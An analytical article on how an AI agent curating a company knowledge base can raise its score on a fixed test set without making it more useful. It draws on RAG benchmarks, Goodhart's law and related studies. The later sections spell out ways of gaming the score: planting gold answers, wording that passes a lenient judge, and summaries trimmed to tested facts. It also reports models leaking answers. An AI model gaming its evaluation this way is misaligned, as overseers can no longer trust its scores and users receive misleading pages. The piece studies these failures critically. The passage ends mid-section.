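# Goodhart effects when a knowledge base is curated against a fixed question set

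## How a knowledge base is curated and scored with test questions

A knowledge base is a collection of documents that people or AI systems search for answers, such as a company's help articles, troubleshooting guides and internal policies. Some companies and researchers now hand part of its upkeep to a curating agent, an AI agent that creates, rewrites, merges, links and deletes documents. To check whether its edits help, they can use a fixed question set, a list of test questions with expected answers that stays the same while the documents change. Goodhart effects arise when the agent raises its score on those questions without making the documents more useful to the people who consult them.

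### From a question to a mark

Most systems that answer questions from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They fetch passages that look relevant, and then a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes the answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words, and their system fetched five or ten of them per question during training.

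In *WixQA*, Cohen, Burg and colleagues (2025) released 200 questions from real customers of the website builder Wix, along with the 6,221 help articles that should answer them. In one question, a customer can no longer open an old email account, wants to change the password, and has a recovery phone number on file.

Software typically splits the articles into passages and indexes them long before the customer types anything. An index can match passages by shared words or by meaning. For the second kind, an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages about similar things get similar lists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises storing both kinds of index, since word matching finds exact names and part numbers while embeddings find paraphrases.

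When a question arrives, the retriever compares it with the index and fetches the k best matches. Cohen and colleagues set k to 5. The model's prompt contains the question and the fetched text, but nothing else from the knowledge base. According to *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026), the model cannot compensate if the retriever misses the relevant passage. That is a fair rule for a company's private facts but too strong for general knowledge, which a model may remember from its training. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built still answered 11.8% correctly when none of the fetched passages contained the answer.

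Each test question comes with a gold answer, which the test counts as correct. Lewis and colleagues scored short factual questions by exact match, which gives the system the point only if its answer is the same as the gold answer. This works for a date or a surname, but no system will reproduce the gold answer to the Wix question word for word. That answer is two lists of eleven steps each, which support experts assembled from two articles.

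Cohen and colleagues used an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the question, the gold answer and the system's answer. It rates how much of the gold answer's essential information the system's answer includes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra material doesn't lower the score unless it would stop the customer from solving the problem.

The marking method can decide which system looks best. Cohen and colleagues tried four language models with the same embedding retriever on the 200 customer questions. GPT-4o's answers shared the fewest words with the gold answers (an overlap score of 0.37) but got the best rating from the judge (0.85), while Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most overlap (0.43) and the worst rating (0.76). The judge was also GPT-4o, which may have raised the ratings of GPT-4o's answers. Newer systems do better than these 2025 results. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*,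 reached 0.96 on the same benchmark by letting the model search several times and open documents, where the older systems fetched once.

In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a judge by having three people re-mark 240 answers without seeing its marks. The people and the judge agreed on 89.6% of the answers, and the judge's scores were about two percentage points higher on average. That is accurate enough to compare systems whose scores are far apart, but it does not protect against a bad gold answer. The Wix judge is not given the help articles, so if Wix changed its login procedure and nobody updated the test, the judge would mark down an answer that gave the new, correct steps.

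### What a curating agent does

Lewis and colleagues took their documents as given. In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed a different approach in a short note called "LLM Wiki". As *Knowledge Compounding* (Wen and Ku, 2026) describes it, an agent compiles the raw sources once into a wiki of linked pages, and later questions are answered from the wiki instead of the sources. Several open-source versions followed.

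Ming and colleagues at Tencent's WeChat built LLM-Wiki, a fuller system based on this idea. For each new source passage, the agent selects the relevant existing pages, writes or updates pages, and adds links between them. Each page has a one-line summary, a list of facts, links to related pages and references to the sources. One test question asks when the father of John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst, died. The answering system searches for John V's page, follows its link to his father, Ernest I, and reads the date there. For the benchmark that contains this question, the agent turned 3,440 passages into 5,825 pages, not counting the archived sources.

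LLM-Wiki also keeps a log of recurring faults, such as links to pages that do not exist or facts that the cited source does not support. Each fault becomes a rule for later edits. When Ming and colleagues switched this log off, accuracy fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points on three question sets. The upkeep relied entirely on checking the documents against each other and against their sources. Ming and colleagues used test questions only to measure the finished wiki.

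A curating agent in a company might have six kinds of edit at its disposal:

- create a document, for instance when a new product has no page;
- rewrite one that is out of date or hard to follow;
- merge two that overlap;
- split a long one that mixes several subjects;
- link documents that a reader will need together;
- delete one that is wrong or obsolete.

Pan and Yu (2026), in *Training a Knowledge Base*, gave their agent a smaller set of these: add, edit, delete, link and unlink. A guard merges any new document that nearly duplicates an old one. Splitting would be pointless because every document starts as a single sentence. Other designs limit the agent. Under the guide for wiki-building agents in *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), agents may not edit the original sources, must state in each note where its facts came from, and must not leave two conflicting answers in place without stating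 which takes precedence.

All of these edits affect what the retriever can fetch. Because k is fixed, a new passage that ranks high for some question pushes another out of the results.

An agent with this much freedom needs some signal of whether an edit was a good one. LLM-Wiki gets its signal from checks on the documents. The on-call support system in *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) gets it from use: a reviewing model compares the system's answer with what people went on to say in the same support conversation, and then keeps, updates or deletes the entries behind the answer. A fixed question set offers a third signal, and it leads to a simple loop:

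1. Run all the test questions on the current knowledge base and record the result.
2. Let the agent make an edit on a copy.
3. Run the same questions on the copy, with the same retriever and the same language model.
4. Keep the edit if the result improved, and otherwise reject it.
5. Go back to step 2.

Published systems arrange the parts of this loop differently, but in each one the answers to a set of questions shape what the agent writes. Pan and Yu's agent answers a training question, sees the gold answer, and then edits the knowledge base, with no step that rejects harmful edits. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) describes WriteBack-RAG, which uses questions with known answers to decide what text to add and never deletes any. In *WikiLoop*, Ming, Li and Que (2026) run questions before and after each edit on a copy of the knowledge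 base, but they discard the copy because their aim is to train the agent.

### Why organisations score documents by the answers they produce

The obvious alternatives to test questions are worse or slower. Counting pages is easy, but an agent could double the count by copying every page without making the knowledge base more useful. Having experts read each edited page is a serious check, but it is far too slow for a knowledge base that changes hundreds of times a day.

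Preparing test questions takes a lot of expert work, but it only has to be done once. For the 200 customer questions at Wix, support experts wrote the gold answers, three colleagues reviewed each one, and two senior experts then checked the whole set. Running a finished set again requires only computing time, which is cheap. Pan and Yu ran their agent through 200 rounds of answering and editing in under seven hours for about $13.

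The measure is also repeatable. If the questions, the retriever and the language model stay the same, a change in the score comes from the edit or from randomness in the model's output, and repeated runs can separate the two. The measure is also closer to what users care about than any property of the pages. An accurate article that the retriever never finds adds nothing to the score, which is right because it doesn't help anyone who relies on the answering system.

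A weakness of this method is that a test set can cover only a small part of a large knowledge base. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that imitates a company's internal files, has 500 questions for 500,000 documents. In a smaller example from Kim and colleagues, a system answers a question about revenue growth, and the three passages it retrieved fully support the answer. If the knowledge base has 100 passages and every test question retrieves those same three, the test covers only 3% of the knowledge base, even if the scores are high.

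Test questions may also differ in kind from the ones users ask. The company study in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), for example, used software to generate its customer-support questions. Cohen and colleagues tested three question sets on the same 6,221 articles. With GPT-4o and the embedding retriever, the judge's average rating was 0.87 on questions that a language model had generated from the articles, 0.85 on real customer questions with expert answers, and 0.77 on questions distilled from chatbot conversations. A single score for document quality therefore depends on who wrote the questions, though some of the gap may come from the style of the gold answers.

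### Score and usefulness

Two quantities need separate names. The *score* is the average mark over the fixed question set. If K is the knowledge base, q₁ to qₙ are the n test questions, and m(K, q) is the mark for the answer to question q (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), then

S(K) = (1/n) × [m(K, q₁) + m(K, q₂) + … + m(K, qₙ)].

*Usefulness* is the share of real users' questions that get a correct answer. Let p(q) be the share of all user questions that are question q, so that these shares add up to 1, and let c(K, q) be 1 if the answer to q really is correct and 0 if it is not. Then

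U(K) = Σ p(q) × c(K, q),

where the sum runs over every question that users ask. A question that makes up 3% of traffic counts for thirty times as much as one that makes up 0.1%.

Pan and Yu define the quality of a document store in almost the same way, as its expected accuracy on a question drawn from some distribution. Score and usefulness both fit this definition, but they differ in two ways. The distribution for the score gives equal weight to every question on the test list and none to any other, while the distribution for usefulness is the questions users actually ask. The score also depends on what the marker accepted (m), whereas usefulness depends on what was true and answered the user's question (c).

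An organisation can compute the score at any time, but it can at best estimate usefulness from a sample, because nobody has a complete list of users' future questions or the correct answers to them. The score therefore ends up as the agent's target, and Goodhart's law applies. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It covers several distinct mechanisms, and more than one of them can operate in the same knowledge base.

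### A running example

A hypothetical company has a knowledge base that covers 100 topics. Its fixed question set has 200 questions, as many as the expert-written Wix set, with eight on each of only 25 topics. Those topics are a sensible choice because they attract 60% of all user questions. The other 75 topics share the remaining 40%, so an average tested topic gets 2.4% of user questions and an average untested one about 0.5%.

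The 200 test questions make up only 2% of the questions users ask. Other questions on the tested topics make up 58%, which brings the total for those topics to 60%.

| Kind of question | Share of user questions | Share of the test | Accuracy at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact test questions | 2% | 100% | 60% |
| Other questions on the 25 tested topics | 58% | none | 60% |
| Questions on the 75 untested topics | 40% | none | 60% |

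Write a, b and c for the accuracy on the three kinds of question, in the order of the table. If the judge marks without error, the score is simply a, and usefulness is

U = 0.02a + 0.58b + 0.40c.

At the start, the answering system gets 120 of the 200 test questions right, and the score and usefulness are both 60%. The company then has a curating agent edit the documents and keeps each edit that raises the score.

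## Why the score and real usefulness come apart

Suppose that several hundred edits later the company's score has risen from 60% to 90%. The LLM judge accepts 180 of the 200 answers, but experts who recheck them find that only 174 are really correct. On other questions about the 25 tested topics, accuracy has gone from 60% to 66%. On the 75 untested topics it is still 60%. With these invented figures, usefulness is

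U = 0.02 × 87% + 0.58 × 66% + 0.40 × 60% ≈ 64%.

The company sees a gain of 30 points, and its users get a gain of four.

### Three parts of the gap

The 26 points that now separate score and usefulness come from different places. Sorting them out takes two more quantities. Let T be the share of test answers that really are correct, here 87%. Let F be the true accuracy on fresh questions, meaning new questions that someone draws in the same way as the test questions, from the same topics in the same proportions. If the 25 tested topics are about equally popular, F is 66%. Then for any knowledge base

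S − U = (S − T) + (T − F) + (F − U).

| Part of the gap | What it compares | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Marking error, S − T | judged and true accuracy on the test questions | 90 − 87 = 3 points |
| Fitting, T − F | true accuracy on the test questions and on fresh ones like them | 87 − 66 = 21 points |
| Coverage, F − U | true accuracy on fresh test-like questions and on what users ask | 66 − 64 = 2 points |

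Marking error includes the judge's mistakes and incorrect gold answers. Coverage contributes little to the gap here only because accuracy on the untested topics held steady. Each point lost on those topics would widen the gap by 0.4 points.

Any of the three parts of the gap can be negative. A strict judge or a test made of unusually hard questions makes the score too low. A gap does not prove a Goodhart effect, since the test may have been poor from the beginning. In the example, all three parts were zero at the start, so the whole gap opened while the agent was editing.

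These causes need different remedies. A better judge would not reduce fitting to the question set, and a thousand more questions on the same 25 topics would not extend coverage beyond them.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar split to explain why image-recognition programs did worse on new test images than on old ones. Its "adaptivity gap" corresponds to fitting and its "distribution gap" to coverage. It has no separate term for marking, but it does have one for the random error that comes from drawing a limited number of new images.

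### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The split shows where the gap between the score and usefulness is. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimisation opens such a gap. They describe a regulator who cannot fully observe a goal and so acts on a measurable proxy. Here the regulator is the company, the goal is usefulness and the proxy is the score.

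*Regressional* effects come from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so picking the highest proxy value also means picking a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be better than average, but they won't be the best players. In a knowledge base, the top-scoring version is probably good and probably also lucky. The luck shows up as fitting, or as marking error if it was in the judge's marks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest, because a higher score still means higher expected usefulness, and someone who knows the size of the noise can discount for it.

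*Extremal* effects appear when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which anyone had checked the proxy. Some wind gauges read too low above the speed they were built for, so a rule that links measured wind to damage fails in the worst storms. An LLM judge may have a similar limit. Ming and colleagues found good agreement between their judge and human markers, but they checked ordinary answers, and an agent that has reworked its pages hundreds of times to raise its score may produce answers of a different kind. The remaining failures also change as the score rises. At 60%, most of the 80 wrong answers probably point to real defects in the documents. At 97%, the last six may come from ambiguous questions or bad gold answers, and editing the documents to pass those doesn't help users.

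*Causal* effects arise when the proxy and the goal move together for a reason that the intervention bypasses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. In the same way, a company's 25 tested topics may have been a fair guide to all 100 while human editors maintained the whole knowledge base, because their work improved tested and untested topics alike. An agent that works only on the tested topics raises the score without improving the others, so the coverage gap grows. The most direct causal case in Manheim and Garrabrant is a teacher who changes the grades, and pasting gold answers into documents comes close to that.

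*Adversarial* effects involve a second party with a different goal. The standard example, which may be apocryphal, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In the formal version, the regulator adds the proxy to the agent's own goal, and the agent finds a cause of the proxy that the regulator had ignored because it had never varied. A curating agent rewarded by the score has a reason to write sentences that match the test's gold answers, unlike human authors who have never seen the test. This doesn't require ill will, only a reward that differs from usefulness. The agent can work through noise, extremes or causal shortcuts, so adversarial effects can enlarge any of the three parts of the gap.

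These categories name the different cases but do not predict how large an effect will be. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes Manheim and Garrabrant's work as a set of case distinctions, not a full formalisation. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) go further by separating a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, with harm more likely when very large discrepancies are relatively common.

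It is easy to construct a large gap between a knowledge base's score and its usefulness. If a company replaced every document with a list of the 200 test questions and their gold answers, the score would rise to about 100%, while usefulness would fall to 2% plus whatever the language model can answer unaided. No sensible company would accept that edit in one go, but the score alone would give no reason to reject it.

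### How much of a gain can be luck

Fitting doesn't require planted answers. Selection is enough to produce it. Take 100 versions of the knowledge base that are all equally useful, each able to answer 60% of fresh questions, though not the same 60%. On a test of n questions, the score of a version with true accuracy p typically misses p by one standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

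If the errors are independent, the best of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors, or nearly 9 points, above the true value. The company would choose a version that scores about 69% and believe it had made good progress, but its users would notice no improvement. Rerunning the test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because reruns average out randomness in the language model's output, while this error comes from which 200 questions are on the list.

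Versions of one knowledge base are not independent, because they share most of their pages and give the same answers to most questions. If they differ on only 20 of the 200 questions, the best of 100 versions looks about 2.7 points better by luck, rather than the 9 points expected if they were independent. A longer test also helps, but halving the error takes 800 questions instead of 200.

Choosing once among finished versions is a limited problem. The curation loop is worse because it is adaptive. The company runs the test after every edit and builds the next edit on whichever version scored best. Lucky gains therefore add up over successive edits, whereas a single choice would keep only the gain of the chosen version.

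A toy model illustrates the difference. Each edit changes the answer to one of 200 test questions, chosen at random, and the new answer has a 60% chance of being correct regardless of the old one. The edit does the same to a proportionate number of the other questions users ask, so on average it doesn't improve accuracy. The company keeps an edit only if the test score rises, so test answers can change from wrong to right but not from right to wrong. After t attempted edits, the expected share of wrong test answers is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6/200)ᵗ.

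| Number tried | Score of the best of that many independent versions | Score after that many small edits, kept only if the score rises | Accuracy on fresh questions in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 70% | 60% |
| 500 | 70% | 91% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 98% | 60% |

The agent in this model never sees a gold answer. It learns only whether the score went up after each edit, yet a thousand such signals are enough to fit the test almost perfectly. Many real edits do fix something, but the model treats every edit as a coin toss to isolate how much luck can add to the score beyond those fixes. An agent that sees the gold answer after each question, as Pan and Yu's does, can fit the test without relying on luck.

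### The evidence that reuse did little harm

By this reasoning, the standard image-recognition benchmarks should have been very unreliable by 2019, because researchers had spent almost ten years tuning their programs on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Recht and colleagues checked this by building new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They used the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

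Every program tested did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

But the newest programs tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. If years of tuning had mostly overfitted the programs to the old test, the newest should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10 the best program fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. The ranking hardly changed, and a one-point lead on the old test corresponded to a lead of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. In the terms used above, the gap came mostly from coverage and very little from fitting.

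This is a serious argument for worrying less about a fixed question set. It is also a reason not to attribute every score drop on new questions to fitting the old ones, because the new questions may just be harder. But I doubt it applies to a curated knowledge base, mainly because of what curators can carry over from the test into the knowledge base.

The image researchers adjusted designs and settings, which affect how a program treats every image and have little room to record what one test image showed. The programs learned from a separate collection of training images. A knowledge base is text, and the answer to a test question usually fits into a sentence or a short list. Two hundred such answers would be hard to notice among several thousand pages. Recht and colleagues mention training directly on the test set as the extreme form of adaptivity. An agent that can read the gold answers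 does the equivalent whenever it copies one into a document.

Small question sets and fast revision probably also widen the gap between the score and real usefulness. The 95% margin of error is about one point either way with 10,000 images, but nearly seven points with 200 questions at 60% accuracy. Pan and Yu's agent completed its 200 rounds in hours rather than years.

Shin (2026), in *The Corpus-Provenance Gap in RAG Evaluation*, extends the comparison with training data. Shin argues that documents in a retrieval system play the same role, so scores are inflated whenever someone writes the test questions from documents already in the store. Every question then has a matching document, and the test never measures what the system does when the answer is missing. Among the teams Shin had worked with, the overlap was often 100%. Shin offers experience but no experiment to support this argument,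 and it seems too strict for a company's own documents, where a question about the refund policy *should* have a matching page. The lack of unanswerable questions is a real coverage problem, but fitting begins when the agent writes documents from the test questions.

The ImageNet result is thus better evidence about tuning a retriever than about editing the pages it searches.

### Three patches in MemPalace

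Even retrieval code can be tuned to single questions. MemPalace is an open-source memory system for AI assistants that stores conversations word for word and searches them later. Its developers launched it in April 2026 with a perfect result on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. They measured recall at 5, which counts a question as passed if a conversation containing the answer is among the five best matches.

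Plain search by meaning had reached 96.6%. Broader changes, such as extra weight for shared keywords and for conversations from the right period, brought this to 99.4% with a language model reordering the results. Three questions still failed. The developers looked at those three and wrote a patch for each:

- a boost for conversations that contain a phrase quoted in the question;
- a boost for conversations that mention a person named in it;
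- patterns that catch reminiscences, such as "when I was in high school", for a question about a school reunion.

The result was 500 out of 500. HackerNoon's *Resident Evil Star Milla Jovovich Shipped an AI Memory System* reported that a public audit had documented the three hand-coded boosts. The maintainers accepted the criticism. The project's page now describes the last step as teaching to the test and gives 98.4% on 450 held-out questions as the honest figure. Dey and Viradecha (2026) praise the correction in their independent analysis of the system, *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory*.

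The 1.6-point gap between 100% and 98.4% doesn't measure the effect of fitting alone, because the perfect run used a language model to reorder the results and the held-out run did not. The patches addressed three of the 500 questions, so they can't have added more than 0.6 points. The 450 held-out questions were not entirely unseen, because the developers separated them only after the patches existed and had based earlier improvements on failures across the full set.

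A much larger gap arises because the score measured whether the system found the right conversation, not whether it answered the question. Dey and Viradecha put its answer accuracy at about 67%.

MemPalace's problem is related to the curation problem but differs from it because the patches changed retrieval code, although the one for reminiscences also added short summaries of the user's statements to the index. A boost for names applies to every question that contains a name, so it may well help with new questions. Text that an agent writes to pass a particular test can be far more specific.

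### What carries over when agents rewrite their own instructions

The closest controlled measurement of fitting in text concerns skills, which are instructions, checklists or code that an AI agent loads before starting a task. In a self-evolving method, the agent practises on training tasks, rewrites the skill in response to its failures, and practises again. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested how much of the improvement carried over to tasks the agent had never seen.

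They compared five self-evolving methods and a sixth in which the model writes a skill once and leaves it alone. Each method faced six benchmarks:

- editing spreadsheets;
- writing programs for clinical-trial data;
- writing programs for bioinformatics;
- fixing bugs in software;
- answering clinicians' health questions;
- making scientific visualisations.

Every method used the same language model, the same agent and the same split into training, validation and test tasks, with at most 20 rounds of rewriting. Most benchmarks had 40 training and 20 validation tasks. No method had access to the test tasks until its final skill was chosen.

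*Carry-over* is how much of a gain on the questions or tasks used for tuning also appears on held-out ones, which the agent never sees and which never influence the edits it keeps. Piao and colleagues call it retention and calculate it as the gain on held-out test tasks minus the gain on training tasks, both measured against the same agent without a skill. Zero or more means the whole gain carried over. In the running example, true accuracy rose by 27 points on the test questions, which were used for tuning, and by 6 on fresh ones, so carry-over by this formula is −21 points, which is the fitting term with its sign reversed.

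Test tasks may be harder than training tasks, so it matters to measure a skill's gains against the same agent without the skill. On the spreadsheet benchmark, the agent without a skill solved 42.5% of the training tasks but only 27.5% of the test tasks. Without this baseline, the 15-point difference would look like overfitting to the training tasks.

Six methods on six benchmarks gave 36 results, and 21 of them showed an improvement on the training tasks. Of these 21, five kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. In 10 of the 36 results, the agent did worse on the test tasks with its skill than without one.

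| Method and benchmark | Gain on training tasks | Gain on test tasks | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, spreadsheets | +25.0 | +12.5 | −12.5 |
| EvoSkill, spreadsheets | +17.5 | +2.5 | −15.0 |
| GEPA, spreadsheets | +5.0 | −7.5 | −12.5 |
| EvoSkill, clinical programs | +2.5 | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| EvoSkill, bioinformatics programs | +2.5 | 0.0 | −2.5 |

On spreadsheets, half of SkillOpt's training gain did not carry over to the test, but its test result was still the best of the six methods. When gains carry over poorly, the training score exaggerates the progress, though some of the progress may still be real.

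The counts of five, 13 and three are less certain than they look. The test sets had between 17 and 40 tasks, so a single task could move a result by 2.5 to 5.9 points. The two programming benchmarks also shared one training run, so EvoSkill's results for clinical and bioinformatics programs come from the same skill. That skill is counted both among the five that kept everything and among the three that kept nothing. It seems safe to say that broad losses were common, but the exact proportions could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

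Six benchmarks are too few to show whether skills lose more of their gain when test tasks differ more from training tasks. The health benchmark tested agents on medical specialties absent from training, yet it was the only one on which every skill helped.

In one SkillOpt run on the programming tasks, the training score ranked a harmful edit above a helpful one. In round 2 the method added general checks, such as verifying that all required files exist and that tables have the right number of rows and columns. The training score rose by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In round 9 it extended an instruction to create a summary file from tasks that require one to all tasks. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5.

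Piao and colleagues found the same thing in other forms when they read the finished skills. One skill specified column names and an output file as if every task had them. Another applied a checklist to all tasks without saying when it was relevant. The harmful rules tied every task to a particular column, file or output, though round 2 shows that general rules are not always harmful. These are examples, not a count, but something similar could happen in a help article. A test question might concern a customer in a country with a 30-day refund period, and the agent might rewrite the page to say that refunds are available for 30 days. The page would then give the right answer to the test question but the wrong one to customers in countries with a different refund period.

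A reviewer may have trouble judging such edits by reading them. An LLM judge that read only the finished skills ranked them in the same order as the test results in 108 of 126 pairs, but it did much worse on single edits. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with the real effect on the spreadsheet tasks and about zero on the programming tasks, and it rated both of the SkillOpt edits as harmful.

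Piao and colleagues also built an alternative that stores only a guide for writing skills. The agent writes a new skill for each task and then discards it, so details of one task cannot leak into the next. The method accepts a revised guide only when the validation tasks that newly succeed outnumber those that newly fail by more than two to one. This method had the best test result on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points, but unlike the others, it could also check its output and retry once, so it's unclear how much of the lead came from discarding task details. A knowledge base can't discard such details anyway, because its purpose is to store particular facts.

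That difference affects how far the skill results apply to documents. An agent loads its whole skill for every task, so one bad rule can harm any of them, whereas a bad page affects only the questions that retrieve it. A short skill also has to serve all 40 training tasks at once, so it has to be somewhat general, while a knowledge base has room for a separate passage for every test question. A knowledge base could therefore be fitted more closely to its test questions than a skill to its training tasks, with less damage to unrelated questions until the added passages start to compete with other pages in the search results.

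## Answers planted in the knowledge base

A planted answer is text that an agent adds because it matches a gold answer, whether or not a reader needs it there. Suppose the hypothetical company stores files for its customers, and one test question is "How long do I have to restore a deleted file?" The gold answer is "60 days". Under the company's full rule, customers on paid plans have 60 days, customers on free plans have 30, and nobody can restore a file that an administrator has erased. If the agent adds a page with the test question as its heading and "60 days" underneath, the answering system will very likely pass that question from then on. A customer on the free plan who relies on the same page may miss the 30-day limit and lose a file.

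### How a planted answer earns its mark

The planted text has to get through the retriever, the language model and the judge, in that order.

A passage that repeats the question's wording tends to rank above an article that covers the subject in its own words. This is obvious with a word-matching index, but embedding retrievers also look past the wording only partly, as Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025). They wrote questions about facts in Wikipedia articles and built pairs of passages that differed in one respect. The retrievers gave higher scores to passages that were short, put the relevant sentence at the start, used a name exactly as the question did, or repeated the name. A question-and-answer page written for a single test question usually has most of these features.

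Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the features in a harder test. One passage repeated the name from the question twice and added a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. The other passage contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after it. Eight retrievers chose the passage with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. The test is harsh, since few help articles surround a fact with sentences on another subject. But it shows that the form of a passage strongly affects whether retrievers choose it, and a planted passage has both the form they favor and the answer.

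The language model then takes its answer mostly from the text it is given. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it received the passage with the buried answer. Fayyaz and colleagues also made a version of the question-like passage that contained a plausible but false answer. The retrievers preferred this version every time, and the GPT-4o models did 34% worse with it than with no passage. The models therefore copy false answers as well as true ones. Newer models may be less likely to accept a lone sentence, but they can check one about a company's private rules only against the other retrieved passages.

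The judge compares the answer with the gold answer, finds a near copy, and passes it.

The retriever, the answering model and the judge all work as they should when an answer is planted in the knowledge base. A good retriever should give a high rank to a passage that answers the question, a good answering model should stick to its sources, and a good judge should accept an answer that agrees with the gold one. Planting is therefore hard to prevent by improving the answering system.

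### From crude to subtle

Planted answers take several forms, and the less crude ones are harder to recognise on the page.

| Form | What the agent might write about deleted files |
|---|---|
| Bare answer string | "60 days", in a list of answers to other test questions |
| Question-and-answer page | The test question as a heading, with "60 days" below it |
| Sentence phrased to suit the judge | "Depending on the account, customers have 30, 60 or 90 days." |
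| Summary limited to tested facts | The long article on deletion, cut down to the three facts that the test questions cover |

A bare answer string is the least effective, because it shares few words with the question. An embedding retriever can still rank it somewhat higher if the retriever's underlying model already associates the question with that answer. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers on pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer. They first measured how strongly each underlying model predicted the usual answer. The stronger the prediction, the more the retriever favoured the sentence containing that answer, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The correlations fell to between 0.13 and 0.30 when the sentence with the predicted answer was about a different relation and so did not answer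 the question.

Avigad and colleagues used template sentences and very short answers, so the size of the effect in real documents is uncertain. A model is unlikely to have any expectation about one company's retention period, so a bare "60 days" has little chance of being retrieved. It may have expectations about widely known facts, however. If a famous product's price has changed since the model was trained, the same bias could favour a page with the old price over one with the new price.

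The question-and-answer page does best in retrieval, but a search for the text of the test questions will easily find it. An agent can evade that search by rewording the heading.

A sentence in the knowledge base can be phrased to exploit the judge's marking rules. The judge for the Wix questions, for example, allows most extra material, so a sentence that gives three possible periods before a file is deleted might pass because one of them is right, even though a customer who reads it still won't know which one applies.

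Vague wording can also raise a score. LoCoMo is a widely used benchmark for AI memory systems, with 1,540 questions about long conversations. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) tested its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every question. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the answers that named the right topic and left out every detail. A stronger judge would presumably accept fewer. With this one, an agent could gain marks by replacing precise statements that are sometimes wrong with vague ones.

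The subtlest form is a summary that keeps only what the test questions cover. Each sentence can be true, well written and properly sourced, so a reviewer who checks the summary sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong. The harm comes from what the agent has cut, such as the 30-day limit for free plans and the exception for files that an administrator has erased.

### What planting is worth to users

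Suppose the agent in the running example plants correct answers to 70 of the 80 test questions that the system gets wrong at the start, and changes nothing else. The score rises from 60% to 95%. The exact test questions make up 2% of what users ask, so usefulness becomes

U = 0.02 × 95% + 0.58 × 60% + 0.40 × 60% = 60.7%.

Users gain 2% of 35 points, or 0.7 points. Each planted answer raises the score by half a point and usefulness by a hundredth of a point.

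Raising accuracy by 1.2 points on the other questions about the 25 tested topics would have helped the company's users just as much. On a 200-question test, that improvement would add two or three correct answers, too few to distinguish from chance. An agent rewarded by the score therefore gains far more from planting answers than from an equally useful general improvement.

The figure of 0.7 points assumes that planted pages do not affect any other question, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A page about restoring files may help customers who ask something similar in different words. Each point of accuracy gained on other questions about the tested topics adds 0.58 points to usefulness. But the page headed "60 days" may mislead customers on free plans, and a 1.2-point drop in accuracy on those other questions would cancel the benefit of planting 70 correct answers.

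### What models do when they can see the answers

The closest measurements of how often this happens come from models that write something other than documents. Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026), in *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*, developed FeedQ, a method for finding good questions to ask about medical texts. It can be used, for example, to extract from a case report every side effect that the patient suffered. A language model sees the report and the gold answers, and writes questions meant to elicit those answers. Another step answers the questions from the report and compares the results with the gold answers. The writing model then receives lists of the facts that its questions found, missed or wrongly added, and revises the questions, for up to five rounds.

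The easy way to do well at this is to put the answer in the question, as in "Is the patient's hemoglobin 7.2 g/dL?" Sharif and colleagues expected this, so they had a language model check each set of questions and rewrite any that gave an answer away. Before filtering, at least one question contained gold text verbatim in 42% to 55% of rounds, depending on the dataset. When they read 600 filtered sets by hand, they found only five with a leak.

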